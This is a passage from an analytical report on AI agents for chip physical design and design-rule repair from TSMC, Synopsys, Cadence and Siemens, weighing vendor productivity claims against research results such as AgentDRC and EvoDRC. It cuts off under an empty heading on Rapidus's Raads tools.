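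The survey has its own weaknesses as a test of TSMC's claim. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in the subject. The survey also drew particularly many participants from processor and AI accelerator projects, so its averages may not apply to simpler chips. This mix may make the survey more relevant to A14, because companies that make processors and AI accelerators are among the most likely to pay for the newest node.

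Late projects also complicate the baseline, because Sarkar's 18 months could be either the time companies plan for or the time they actually need, and these differ if most projects run late. Layout comes near the end, so layout engineers often have to absorb delays from earlier stages. If the final netlist arrived two months late, a team that could lay it out again in one month instead of three would still meet its date. The customer would get a more reliable schedule even if the planned length of the project did not change.

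### Whether development includes the first chips

It also matters whether the 18 months end at tape-out or at first revenue. In the interview reposted by Design & Reuse, Sarkar says TSMC wants to help customers "get to a successful tape-out and get to revenue". Tape-out ends the design work, but revenue comes only after the foundry has made the chips and the customer has tested them.

Agents that lay out chips don't speed up manufacturing. If the 18 months include six for manufacturing and testing the first chips, design takes 12 months, and the whole saving has to come from those. The agents would still have to do nine months of work three times as fast, or seven and a half months of work five times as fast, but those amounts would now be 75% or about 63% of the design work. If verification takes half of the design work, speeding up layout alone can't produce the saving at either speed.

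First-silicon success, in which the first version of a chip to come back from the factory is good enough for production, is also rare. Only 5% of participants working on fixed-design chips reported it in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The 2024 result was already the lowest in more than twenty years, as Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* notes, and the decline was especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had begun to design their own chips.

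If all 320 of these participants answered the question, 5% is only 16 people, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain a fall of this size. Siemens recruited participants the same way in both years, so the two results are easier to compare with each other than with those from before 2024. Part of the fall may still come from a change in who took part, since Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports more participation from processor and AI accelerator projects.

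Logic errors remain a major reason for making another version of a chip. Participants also blamed firmware (the built-in software that runs on the chip), safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Better layout could prevent some of the power, clocking and timing problems, but it would not fix a processor that computes wrong results or firmware that fails to start.

Faster layout would speed up the repair, though. If engineers need two months to correct a chip and the factory needs four to remake it, agents could take some time off the two months. A customer whose first version fails would then save a few more weeks, but would still start selling its chip about half a year later than a customer whose first version worked.

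### Five minutes instead of two days

Jim Chang, deputy director of TSMC's 3DIC Methodology Group, had made a much more dramatic comparison a year earlier, at a Silicon Valley conference in September 2025. He said that AI software finished in five minutes a task that would take TSMC's engineers two days. Kaohoon International's *TSMC Unveils AI-Driven Chip Design with Tenfold Energy Efficiency* adds that tools from TSMC's partners found better solutions to some of the hardest design problems than TSMC's own experienced engineers did.

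The reports do not name the task. Chang's group develops methods for 3D integrated circuits, which combine several stacked or side-by-side chips in one package, so the task probably came from that work. TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* lists substrate layout among the jobs where AI already helps. A substrate is the base that carries the chips and connects them to the circuit board. Arranging its connections would fit Chang's description, but so would several other jobs.

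The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Wang (2025), in *Can Synopsys and TSMC Accelerate Next-Gen Chip Design With AI?*, summarised the news as AI "completing designs" in minutes and linked the same demonstrations to a cut of up to tenfold in AI chips' power use. Kaohoon International reports that TSMC expects the tenfold cut from several innovations together, including packages that combine several small chips. Later in the same article, Wang describes the five-minute job more cautiously as work that used to take engineers two days.

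Assuming eight-hour working days, the software was about 190 times as fast as the engineers. Sarkar's much lower figure of three to five times is consistent with this, because a program can do the whole of a narrow task with a clear goal, while a full design job also includes waiting, checking and changes of plan. But the result gives little support to Sarkar's schedule. Eighteen months contain roughly 390 working days, so a two-day task is about 0.5% of that time. To save six months, a project would need about 65 such tasks, each delaying all the work that came after it.

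## The Synopsys and Cadence agents that would use the kit

Layout engineers had help from AI before language models could run their tools. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020 and Cadence introduced Cerebrus in 2021, and both use machine learning to search for good tool settings. An engineer lists the settings the program may change, gives a range for each, and defines a score that combines speed, power and area. The program runs the layout tool many times, learns which combinations raise the score, and uses that to choose the next ones. According to Tom's Hardware, DSO.ai covers synthesis, floorplanning, and place and route. In GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design*, a Cadence executive says the company started with this kind of optimisation about six years earlier and has moved on to automating the design work itself.

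An optimiser uses only its settings and the resulting scores. Ten settings with four possible values each give about a million combinations, so a search of 200 runs covers 0.02% of them. Machine learning helps the program choose which combinations to try. But if a badly placed memory forces wires to take a detour, every run may score poorly, and the optimiser can't identify the cause. It also can't move the memory unless the engineer included the memory's position among the settings.

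An agent can find from the timing report that most of the late paths pass the same memory, then add a command to the script to move that memory. However, its language model may give a plausible but wrong explanation for a problem, whereas an optimiser measures the effect of every change. The two methods can be combined, so that the agent chooses which settings to vary and the optimiser searches for the best values. Cadence still develops Cerebrus alongside its agents. Digital Engineering 24/7's *Cadence, TSMC Work Together to Advance Design of AI Silicon* (2026) reports that Cerebrus now supports NanoFlex Pro, TSMC's system for mixing different types of standard cell in one block.

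### Synopsys's help during a run

Synopsys (2026) announced in April that it was working with TSMC on "agentic run assistance" for A14. The assistance is part of Fusion Compiler, the Synopsys tool that takes a design from synthesis through routing, and it looks for ways to improve timing at different stages of the flow.

The stage matters because fewer repairs are possible as the layout fills up. After synthesis, the tool can still rearrange the logic freely, since no cell has a position yet. After placement, it can swap an ordinary cell for a Boost Cell or move connected cells closer together. Once the clock tree exists, it can also adjust when the clock reaches a particular flip-flop. After routing, moving a cell means removing finished wires, and the new wires may make other paths late.

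Early repairs therefore take less work, but they rely on estimates. The Open910 processor, for example, seemed to meet its timing until routing. An assistant that relied on the earlier estimate would have found nothing urgent to repair. To do better, it would have to predict which paths routing will slow down, such as those that cross a crowded region, and leave them some spare time. TSMC's engineers probably know a good deal about where this happens on A14, so the ADK could help with that prediction.

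Synopsys says the assistance improves PPA and productivity on A14, but gives no figures. It says the assistance identifies opportunities, without specifying whether the software makes the changes or suggests them to an engineer. On 23 September, the day of TSMC's North American forum, Synopsys (2026) presented its continuing work with TSMC on A14 and AI-assisted workflows.

### Autopilot and the Implementation Agent

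Synopsys calls its family of agents AgentEngineer. In September 2025, the company described the technology as under development and had demonstrated only a first prototype (Synopsys, 2025). On 28 September 2026, it announced a range of agents and Autopilot, the platform that runs them.

Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, counts seven specialised agents. In the announcement, reposted as Design And Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, Synopsys lists six areas of work:

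- verification of the chip's logic
- system validation, which includes getting software to run on the chip
- physical implementation
- analogue design
- manufacturing, which includes preparing the masks
- simulation and analysis of physical behaviour, such as resonance or combustion

Synopsys may count simulation and analysis as two agents, or one of the areas may have two.

The company calls these agents "long-horizon", meaning each can plan and carry out a job with many steps. They pass narrower jobs to task agents. One task agent handles PPA closure, which means getting a design to meet its targets for power and area as well as timing.

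Faisal's account of TSMC's demonstration mentions an "Implementation Agent" from Synopsys. This is almost certainly the long-horizon agent for physical implementation, since no other Synopsys agent would need to write a place-and-route flow. Its relation to the run assistance in Fusion Compiler is less clear. The assistance works within one tool, so the agent may use it during a run and then decide what to do with the results.

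Autopilot coordinates the work of all the agents, stores reusable instructions called skills, records what the agents do, and controls which data they can reach. It also has a persistent memory, so an agent can use what another agent learned weeks earlier. If one agent found that a certain memory block needs more space on its left side, the next agent to lay out that block could start with the wider space. But a spacing that worked on N2P may be wrong on A14, so Autopilot would have to give the ADK's guidelines priority over memories from older nodes.

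Synopsys built the system on standard programming interfaces so that customers can connect their own models, data and agents, according to Electronica Azi's *Synopsys Outlines Vision for Engineering the Future*. A company that already has a program for checking power grids could let the Implementation Agent run it, and could add reports from its earlier chips to the data the agents search. Changing the language model is harder to do safely, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A customer that switched would have to test its flows again.

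Synopsys has also worked with several suppliers of models and computing. In July, Synopsys (2026) showed long-running agents that used Nvidia's Nemotron models. The next day, Synopsys (2026) announced workflows that customers could evaluate on Microsoft Discovery, Microsoft's platform for AI agents in research. Two days after the Autopilot launch, Synopsys (2026) announced GPT-Synopsys and a multi-year agreement that makes OpenAI and Synopsys preferred partners. Customers may still choose another model, but the agreement gives Synopsys a reason to tune its agents for OpenAI's models first.

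Synopsys had more than 50 customer engagements under way by early October and planned general availability for the end of 2026, according to Design And Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot*. An engagement could range from a short trial to work on a real product. TSMC has given no release date for the ADK, so customers may get the agent well before the kit.

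### What InnoStack does

Cadence's *Reimagining Chip Design* (2026) introduced InnoStack in April as the company's "super agent" for physical implementation. InnoStack covers synthesis, place and route, signoff analyses, and small late changes to an almost finished design. Cadence has separate super agents for logic design and verification (ChipStack) and for analogue circuits (ViraStack). AgentStack, an orchestration agent, coordinates all three.

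InnoStack divides a goal into jobs, such as closing the timing of one block, and assigns them to sub-agents. Each sub-agent divides its job into single steps, such as listing late paths, and gives each step to a tool agent. The tool agent issues the commands to Cadence's software and reads the logs.

The agents have two main sources of knowledge. The first, which Cadence calls a Mental Model, is a graph that connects a design's specifications, diagrams, libraries and existing data. An agent could use it to find which part of the processor a late path belongs to and how fast the specification requires that part to be. The second is a set of files called Native Skills, which a language model uses to operate Cadence's tools and interpret their most detailed logs.

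Native Skills cover how to use the tools, and the ADK would add guidance specific to the process. If InnoStack needed to spread out the cells in one crowded region of an A14 chip, a Native Skill could supply the command for lowering the region's density, and the ADK could indicate how far to lower it for that process. Without the kit, the agent would have to try several values or rely on the customer's experience with older nodes.

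InnoStack makes it easier to try several values because it can run many experiments in parallel, varying the constraints, floorplans and targets. Cadence says this finds improvements that teams working by hand could not practically attempt. The claim is plausible, but each experiment needs its own computing time and probably its own software licence. Cadence sells those licences, so it benefits if customers run more experiments.

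### "Agent-ready" flows

Cadence is preparing what it calls "agent-ready" design flows with TSMC, along with matching optimisation and signoff tools. Digital Engineering 24/7 reported this in April without defining the term. The idea is presumably a response to the fact that Cadence and TSMC wrote existing flows for engineers, who can ask a colleague about a vague error message or may remember that the tool always reports a strange number that way.

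A flow for agents would need more of this written down. It would probably need results in a fixed format, error messages that include the cause, and checkpoints that let an agent restart without repeating the whole run. It should also specify which settings an agent may change and within what limits.

One improvement in the same announcement would particularly help agents. Cadence and TSMC adjusted the placement and routing rules so that timing estimates before routing agree better with timing afterwards. An agent comparing five floorplans could save hours of routing by discarding the worst three after placement, but this is safe only if the early estimates rank the floorplans roughly correctly.

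### Levels of autonomy

Both companies describe their progress on a scale that ends at level 5, much as carmakers do for self-driving cars. Cadence announced in June 2026 that ChipStack had reached level 5. At this level, Cadence says, the agent carries out complex design and verification work independently, evaluating its own intermediate results and deciding what to do next. Engineers set the goals, supervise the outcome, and can inspect the work or step in at any time.

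Cadence does not define levels 1 to 4 in that announcement, but Synopsys has outlined most of its own scale. The middle column below follows I-Connect007's description. The last column is an inference about what each level would leave to people in physical implementation.

| Synopsys's level | What the agents do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A single agent performs one step | Choose every step and judge each result |
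| 3 | Several agents carry out a complex action together | Choose the sequence of actions and approve each outcome |
| 4 | Agents change the flow as they learn from results | Set goals and limits, handle unusual failures |
| 5 | Agents make decisions autonomously | Set the goal, supervise, approve the tape-out |

Level 1 presumably covers assistants that answer questions or automate a basic task. The two scales may not match at every level, so a level 4 agent from one company is not necessarily more autonomous than a level 3 agent from the other.

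Cadence's level 5 claim also applies to ChipStack, which writes and verifies logic. Cadence has not announced a level for InnoStack, though it says it is extending full autonomy to its other agents. Physical implementation may be harder to automate to the same degree. A failed test of a chip's logic gives a clear result, and an agent can often rerun the test within minutes. A layout that meets its timing may still waste power, and finding a better one can take another night.

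### A timing-closure job from start to finish

The following example shows how either system could handle timing closure. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the companies' descriptions.

An engineer asks the agent to close timing on an A14 block with 600,000 cells and a clock period of 500 picoseconds. The block's outline is fixed, and its power may rise no more than 1% above that of the first layout. Synopsys's Implementation Agent would pass this job to the task agent for PPA closure, and Cadence's InnoStack would pass it to a sub-agent.

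The agent starts a complete tool run, which takes eight hours. Fusion Compiler would do the layout in Synopsys's system, and Innovus in Cadence's.

**Report.** The timing report contains 1,400 late paths, the worst with a slack of −35 picoseconds.

**Diagnosis.** The agent sorts the late paths by the regions they cross and finds that 1,150 of them run through a narrow channel between two memories. Their slack was positive after placement and became negative only after routing. The congestion map shows more wires than tracks in the channel, so the router sent many of them along longer routes. Congestion is therefore a more likely cause than weak cells.

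The agent goes back to the floorplan and prepares three experiments with changed settings. The first puts Boost Cells on all the late paths. The second allows fewer cells in the channel, and the third moves one memory by 10 micrometres to widen the channel.

**Rerun.** The experiments run at the same time and take another eight hours.

| Experiment | Worst slack | Late paths | Change in power |
|---|---|---|---|
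| Boost Cells on all late paths | +2 ps | 0 | +4.0% |
| Fewer cells in the channel | −14 ps | 420 | +0.2% |
| One memory moved | −6 ps | 250 | +0.1% |

The first experiment fixes the timing but exceeds the power limit, because it replaces 24,000 cells, or 4% of the block, with cells that draw twice the power. Moving the memory fixes the 1,150 paths in the channel and leaves 250 others slightly late. If the agent now uses Boost Cells only on those 250, they should add about 0.7% to the power (4% × 250 ÷ 1,400), for a total increase of 0.8%, which is within the limit.

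**Human approval.** The agent shows the engineer the three results and asks permission to move the memory. The engineer may know something the agent does not, such as that another team has reserved the new position for wires to a neighbouring block. In that case, the next best choice is to thin out the channel and put Boost Cells on the remaining 420 late paths, which would raise power by about 1.4%. The engineer must then decide whether to relax the power limit or ask the other team to give up its space. The agent can calculate how each option would affect this block, but the decision depends on what the rest of the chip needs.

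If the engineer agrees to the move, a final eight-hour run tests the complete repair. The engineer then reviews the results and the list of changed settings, and checks that the agent left the timing safety factors alone. The job has taken five complete runs and 24 hours of tool time. An engineer who started one run each evening would need a working week to complete five runs.

The ADK would matter most when the agent diagnoses the problem and chooses experiments. If TSMC's guidelines included the channel width needed between memories on A14, the agent could set that width correctly in the first floorplan and might avoid the problem.

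### What gains the companies have reported

The published results give little information about jobs like this one. The table includes the gains the two companies and their customers have reported for agents, and one customer project without a figure.

| Agent | Reported gain | Design | Node | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run assistance in Fusion Compiler | Better PPA and productivity, no figure | Not given | A14 | Not given |
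| AgentEngineer, March 2026 | 2 times the productivity, up to 5 times in select cases | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| AgentEngineer, September 2026 | Verification closure up to 50 times as fast, up to 20% more coverage, up to 30% more productivity | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| ChipStack at Nvidia | Validation of logic over 40 times as fast | Not named | Not given | A typical five-week loop |
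| ChipStack at Tenstorrent | Verification up to 4 times as fast | Three blocks | Not given | Not given |
| InnoStack at Socionext | None published | A large system-on-chip | 3 nm | None published |

None of the numbers clearly applies to physical implementation. The largest are for verification, where the node matters much less because the work happens before layout. Synopsys's two productivity figures could include some layout work, but the company does not say so.

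In March, when Synopsys (2026) opened its Converge conference, it said its first multi-agent workflow was already doubling customers' productivity. Six months later, its best productivity result was a 30% gain. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but they probably come from different workflows or different ways of measuring output. The 30% gain is far below the three- to fivefold gain that TSMC projects for digital design. If agents made half of an 18-month project 30% faster, the project would still take about 16 months.

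The claim of "up to" 50 times as fast depends even more on what Synopsys measured, because verification closure can mean reaching every coverage target for a whole chip or only the last few targets for one block. An agent that takes an hour to find missing tests that would take engineers 50 hours to find would justify the figure without much effect on the tape-out date. Synopsys also reports that its agents are twice as efficient with tokens, the units of text that AI companies usually charge for. That would lower a customer's costs but has no direct effect on the quality of the chip.

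Cadence gives a baseline of five weeks for its result at Nvidia. A fortieth of that is 21 hours, which agrees with Cadence's statement that the loop shrinks to less than a day. But Cadence writes in the announcement that each Nvidia engineer "will use" the agents in this way, so the figure may be partly a forecast. Nvidia also has an interest in ChipStack's success because it supplies the product's models and secure software environment.

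I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design* describes the most informative result, from a customer's trial of ChipStack. The customer, apparently the chip designer Tenstorrent, tested the agent on three important blocks for three months and cut verification time by up to a factor of four. "Up to" suggests that this was the result for the best block. The result would be much easier to judge with an average over all three blocks and the number of hours engineers spent helping the agent.

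Other figures from the same announcements have little to do with agents. In the July release, Synopsys reports an 18-fold speedup of PrimeSim, a circuit simulator, from running it on graphics processors. Cadence describes a goal for the industry of cutting chip development from two or three years to as little as two months. Two or three years is also longer than the 18 months that Sarkar gives for a typical project, so percentages from the two companies would not be comparable even if both were measurements.

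### How the two systems compare

Synopsys has published more about when people can intervene. Design And Reuse's *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer* describes workflows in which customers can set checkpoints where the agent stops for approval. In the example above, a checkpoint after the three experiments would avoid an eight-hour run if the engineer rejected the memory's new position. Too many checkpoints would cancel the benefit of an agent that can work overnight. According to All About Circuits, engineers still made the final decisions in early demonstrations.

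Cadence describes supervision more loosely, saying that engineers can inspect and guide ChipStack as needed. It puts more emphasis on limiting what the agent can reach. ChipStack runs in OpenShell, a closed environment from Nvidia that restricts its access to tools and design data. Synopsys also used OpenShell for the agents it showed in July, so neither company has a clear advantage here. OpenShell can stop an agent from sending a netlist outside the company, but it can't stop one from choosing a bad timing setting.

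Both companies allow some choice of language model. Synopsys promises to support its own models, its partners' models and third-party models. Cadence uses Nemotron and says ChipStack is compatible with Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Tenstorrent trial showed that a customer can run ChipStack's model on its own hardware, which would matter if TSMC did not allow the ADK to leave the customer's site.

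The EDA tools would be harder to replace. Cadence wrote its Native Skills for Cadence software. Synopsys says its platform saves tokens by using "privileged" programming interfaces, which suggests that its own agents can get information from its tools that an outside agent cannot. A customer could therefore change the model behind InnoStack fairly easily, but would have much more trouble using InnoStack to run Synopsys's Fusion Compiler. Choosing an agent mostly means choosing a vendor's tools, though customers don't necessarily have to choose TSMC, since Cadence also works with the rival foundries Rapidus and Intel.

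Synopsys reports more customers than Cadence, but Cadence's named example is more relevant. Socionext is using Cadence's InnoStack agent for the physical implementation of a large 3-nanometre chip and plans to use it on other projects, according to Evertiq's *Socionext expands agentic AI to large-scale SoC physical design* (2026). Cadence says Socionext has added its own methods and engineering knowledge to the agent. Because the chip is a commercial design at an advanced node, it is better evidence of practical use than a demonstration on a small block.

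Socionext has not published any gains in time or PPA, and its president has spoken only of the company's aims. The added knowledge also makes the agent's contribution harder to isolate, because a good layout may be partly due to methods that Socionext's engineers developed over many earlier chips. Those engineers also had years of experience with 3-nanometre designs, and no customer yet has comparable experience with A14.

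## Siemens's agent for repairing design-rule violations

According to Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026), TSMC and Siemens, the third large EDA vendor, announced a more specialized agent in September 2026. It repairs design-rule violations in digital layouts and in custom ones, where engineers draw much of the circuit by hand. The agent could serve as the design-rule specialist in the team of agents that TSMC proposes for the ADK, but neither company appears to have said that it will.

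### What design rules forbid

A finished chip never matches its drawing exactly. Wires come out slightly too wide or too narrow, corners become round, and a layer may be slightly misaligned with the one below. Design rules leave a margin for these errors. Foundries refine the rules over years of measuring their processes, according to Siemens' *Design rule checking errors and how Calibre nmDRC helps avoid them* (2025).

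A width rule sets the narrowest wire a designer may draw, because a thinner one might break. A spacing rule sets the smallest gap between two wires, because metal that spreads across the gap would short the two signals. An enclosure rule sets how far a wire must extend past a via, the small vertical plug that connects one metal layer to the next, so that the two still meet properly if the layers are out of line.

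TSMC keeps its limits confidential, so researchers mostly use ASAP7, an open design kit for an imaginary 7-nanometre process. *AgentDRC* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a metal rectangle 14 nanometres wide on a layer where the minimum width is 18. The repair is to widen it by at least 4 nanometres.

Many rules at recent nodes also depend on the surrounding shapes. Wires are now so close together that the pattern for one affects how its neighbours print, and the end of a wire prints differently from its side. One ASAP7 rule requires a gap of 25 nanometres between two metal edges if either is longer than 36 nanometres. Lengthening an edge from 35 to 37 nanometres can therefore cause a spacing violation even though the gap stays the same.

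Another ASAP7 rule requires 27 nanometres between the corners of two vias if the metal above one extends 5 nanometres past it and the metal above the other does not. The checker reports that the vias are too close. The shorter repair is to extend the metal above the other via, so that the two match and the rule no longer applies. The more obvious repair, moving the vias apart, causes new violations nearby.

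Layout tools leave such violations behind because they work with a simplified version of the rules. Checking the foundry's complete rules during routing would take too long on a large design, according to *EvoDRC* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026). *SCALE* (2026) adds that routers repair violations with hand-tuned templates, which cannot keep up as rules gain more conditions. Engineers have to deal with the remaining violations, which can take days or weeks according to industry reports cited in *EvoDRC*.

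### Repairing one violation

Suppose two wires, A and B, run side by side with a gap of 17 nanometres where the rule requires 20. A via connects B to a wire on the layer above. B must extend at least 5 nanometres past the via on each side, and it extends exactly 5. B also carries the signal from the earlier timing example, which had 5 picoseconds to spare after the tool added a buffer.

| Attempt | Gap between A and B (minimum 20 nm) | Metal past the via (minimum 5 nm) | Slack |
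|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 17 nm | 5 nm | +5 ps |
| Move B away from A | 20 nm | 2 nm | +5 ps |
| Reroute B on a higher layer | No longer side by side | 5 nm | −3 ps |
| Move B and the via together | 20 nm | 5 nm | +5 ps |

Moving B by 3 nanometres fixes the spacing, but the via stays where it was, so B no longer covers it properly on the side facing A. Rerouting B satisfies both rules, but the longer path makes the signal arrive late. The design rule check cannot detect this delay because it covers only shapes.

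The last attempt works if the upper wire becomes 3 nanometres longer, so that it still covers the via in its new position. The checker then has to run again, because the longer wire may be too close to something on its own layer. If it is, the agent needs a fourth attempt.

### Why the job suits an agent, and where it can go wrong

The checker gives the same answer every time for the same layout and reports where each violation is, so an agent can try a repair, read the result and undo the change without an engineer judging every attempt. *Who Plans, Who Edits?* (2026) describes an agent for analogue layouts that relies on this kind of checking. The language model chooses edits from a fixed list, and ordinary software applies them to a copy of the layout. The signoff tools then recheck every edit, so the model cannot make a faulty layout pass even if it chooses a bad repair.

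This protection covers only what the tools check. Deleting wire B would also remove the spacing violation, and the design rule check might find nothing wrong, but the signoff comparison with the netlist would detect the missing wire. Timing analysis would detect a slow wire. For an analogue circuit, engineers also simulate the layout with the resistance and capacitance of its real wires.

An agent that reads only the latest report can also keep undoing its own repairs, moving B to fix the spacing and then back to fix the enclosure. A record of earlier attempts makes this less likely. Liu and colleagues' system keeps such a record and returns the version with the fewest violations. That limits the damage from bad repairs, but a version with fewer violations may have worse timing, so a system for real chips would have to score both violations and timing.

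### How Fuse connects to Calibre and Aprisa

Siemens probably built the repair agent on its Fuse EDA AI System. In April 2026, Siemens (2026) announced that it was working with TSMC to use Fuse to automate design-rule work on custom circuits with Calibre, its checker, and to advise engineers and carry out commands in Aprisa, its place-and-route tool. The agent announced in September works with both tools and with Solido, Siemens's software for custom circuits.

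The Fuse system stores design data, reads EDA file formats and searches documents for relevant passages to give a language model. In March, Siemens (2026) added the Fuse EDA AI Agent, in which a supervisor agent plans the work and worker agents carry it out. They operate the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The system can try to recover when a step fails, keeps a log for audits, and lets a company require human approval at chosen points.

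In a digital block, Calibre would report that A and B are too close, and a worker agent would collect the shapes around them and choose a repair. Aprisa would then move the wire and the via and update the timing, and Calibre would check the result. Siemens has not described a repair in this much detail, so this sequence is inferred from what the tools do.

The agent could leave routine violations to an existing program and use a language model only for the rest, which would be cheaper and more predictable than using the model for every repair. *AI-Driven DRC Productivity Optimization* (Nenni, 2025) describes one such program, Calibre DesignEnhancer, which can extend or trim the edges of wires to fix spacing and enclosure violations. It takes the connections between wires into account and returns its changes to the layout tool.

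In July, Siemens (2026) said that updated Fuse agents would continuously test their decisions with its conventional EDA tools. Checking after each step is slower than checking once at the end, but it matters for repairs that depend on one another. If an agent made ten further changes around wire B before it found the enclosure violation, it might have to undo all ten.

### What TSMC's certification covers

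Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* explains that TSMC certifies a tool's results at a particular node as matching the behaviour of real silicon closely enough for design decisions. Certification doesn't mean that the tool has certain features or does well on a benchmark. A circuit simulator must calculate voltages and currents accurately, while for Calibre, certification should mean that it correctly identifies violations of TSMC's rules. The explanation comes from a Siemens marketing manager, but it fits TSMC's practice of issuing certificates by tool category and node.

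TSMC further endorses a tool by including it in a reference flow. The A14 flow for custom circuits, for example, uses Solido to simulate how a circuit ages and heats up.

Neither covers an agent's choice of repairs. In the example above, a certified checker would pass both the layout with the rerouted wire and the one with the moved via, although rerouting the wire makes the signal late. Certifying the agent itself would be harder, because a language model may produce different repairs for the same violation on two runs, and a customer may replace the model. TSMC could instead test the agent on a fixed set of layouts and publish how many it repairs and how the repairs affect timing. Siemens's announcements list no certificate of this kind.

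The agent's tools are also certified for different nodes. In April, Siemens listed certification for Calibre at TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre, A16 and A14 nodes, but for Aprisa only at N2P, and its complete A14 flow is still to come. An A14 customer could therefore check a digital layout with Calibre but might need Cadence's or Synopsys's software to change it. Siemens says Fuse can connect to other companies' tools but has not shown how well the repair agent works with them.

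### What Siemens has reported so far

Siemens has not published how many violations the agent repairs, how much time it saves or how often engineers reject its work. The closest figures are for Calibre Vision AI, a program that groups violations by their likely cause but does not repair them.

Nenni reports that the chip designer AMD used Vision AI on a design with 600 million violations from 3,400 checks. The program sorted them into 381 groups, and engineers found the causes twice as fast. Semiconductor Engineering describes an unnamed company that cut its turnaround time by 40% to 50% on a 3-nanometre chip with the same numbers of violations and checks. This is almost certainly the same project, so the two reported speedups should not count as separate evidence.

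Grouping violations would still help a repair agent a great deal. Siemens' *DRC at scale* says that the first check of a whole chip at 3 nanometres or below often finds hundreds of millions of violations. Most of these must be repeats, because an error inside one standard cell appears again wherever the designer uses that cell. Repairing 600 million violations at one second each would take an agent 19 years, so it has to find the faulty cell and correct it once.

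### Experiments with repair agents

Public research gives a better idea of how well language models repair violations. Liu and colleagues tested their agents on two sets of tasks in ASAP7. The easy set contained errors the researchers had introduced themselves, such as a wire that was too narrow. A single agent using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, repaired 94.3% of these with one attempt at each. The hard set contained violations OpenROAD had failed to fix, and the same agent repaired only 18.3% of them.

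AgentDRC raised the success rate on the hard set to 30.4% by dividing the work. One agent proposes an edit, another selects the relevant shapes, a third works out their distances and directions, and a checker tests whether the edit moves the right shape far enough without hitting a neighbouring shape. The system then applies the edit to the layout and can run the design rule check.

With five attempts per task, the chance that at least one worked was 55.7%. If all tasks were equally hard, a success rate of 30.4% per attempt would give about 84% after five attempts (1 − 0.696⁵ ≈ 0.84). The lower result suggests that the agents fail at some tasks almost every time, so retrying has limited value. Within one attempt, agents that started with the wrong idea rarely recovered, even when they had more steps.

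The system's success rate depended heavily on how the layout was presented to the model. In a version with Google's Gemini 2.0, the success rate over five attempts was 14.2% with a flat list of coordinates. Arranging the shapes by how close they were to the violation raised it to 38.3%, and adding pictures raised it to 41.3%. But using ten neighbouring shapes instead of four lowered the GPT-5 mini version's success rate over five attempts from 55.7% to 40.9%.

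These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. However, Liu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the layout had no violations left. That criterion does not test whether the signals still arrived in time.

Wu and colleagues tried repairing whole blocks, with up to 765 violations each. EvoDRC cuts a layout into regions, most no more than 2 micrometres across, and assigns an agent to each. The agents, which use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, can test a repair on their own region and check that it leaves the circuit's connections intact. After each round, the system records what every accepted edit did and updates its notes on how to repair each layer.

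In up to five rounds, EvoDRC reduced the total number of violations in seven blocks from 1,628 to 432 (73.5%). It removed every violation from two of the blocks. The table shows three of the seven blocks.

| Block | Cells | Violations at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 143 | 244 | 145 | 233 | 217 | 129 | 109 |
| Block 3 | 76 | 89 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 0 | – |
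| Block 7 | 574 | 765 | 394 | 374 | 353 | 284 | 275 |

In Block 1, the second round undid most of the progress from the first, possibly because vias of the same type share one drawing, so an edit that helps one region can harm another. The system tests competing edits to a shared via and keeps the best one, but an agent still plans its repairs from a small part of the layout.

The language model cost $1,152 for all seven blocks, or about $1 for each violation removed. That is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but engineers would still have to repair the remaining 432 violations, which are probably harder than average. Wu and colleagues did not report how the repairs affected timing.

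*EvoDRC* compares agents that started with and without notes that the system had drawn up after the researchers repaired an unrelated circuit by hand. Without the notes, the agents still had the design rules, but the average reduction per block fell from 83.6% to 51.0%. This bears directly on the idea behind the ADK, because it shows that written advice can help an agent a great deal even when it already has the rules. The gap could differ on other designs, because the blocks were tiny and the researchers appear to have run each version only once.

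The blocks also contain unusually many violations. Block 7 started with more than one per cell, whereas the Open910 processor in the OpenLayout experiments ended with about one per 6,000 cells. Scattered violations should be easier to repair because they interfere with one another less. But a real chip is far larger than these blocks, and the survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) finds that repair agents do markedly worse as designs grow and more rules interact.

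### Agents that write the checks

Language models can also help write the checker's rules. A foundry describes each rule in a manual, with text and drawings, and engineers translate it into code the checker can run. Wu and colleagues describe DRC-Coder, a 2025 system whose agents read the descriptions and drawings, write the code, run it and correct their mistakes. *Rule2DRC* (2026) provides a benchmark for agents that write such code.

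This work would help a foundry more than its customers, who receive the finished code with the PDK. It also needs closer human review than repair does. The checker can catch an agent's bad repair, but if an agent leaves a condition out of the checker's code, the checker will miss every violation of that condition. To test a rule with a minimum gap of 20 nanometres, engineers need at least one layout with a gap of 20, which should pass, and one with a gap of 19, which should fail. A rule that depends on the surrounding shapes needs a pair of layouts like this for every combination of conditions.

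## What rival foundries offer, and the cost of switching

Among TSMC's rivals, Rapidus, a young Japanese foundry that plans to start mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027, has come closest to the idea of giving AI agents a foundry's own knowledge. Its AI design tools, called Raads (Rapidus AI-Agentic Design Solution), come into use earlier in a project than TSMC's ADK, when engineers are still writing the Verilog. Rapidus also uses the abbreviation ADK, but for an "assembly design kit", which appears to concern a chip's packaging.

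### What the Raads tools do

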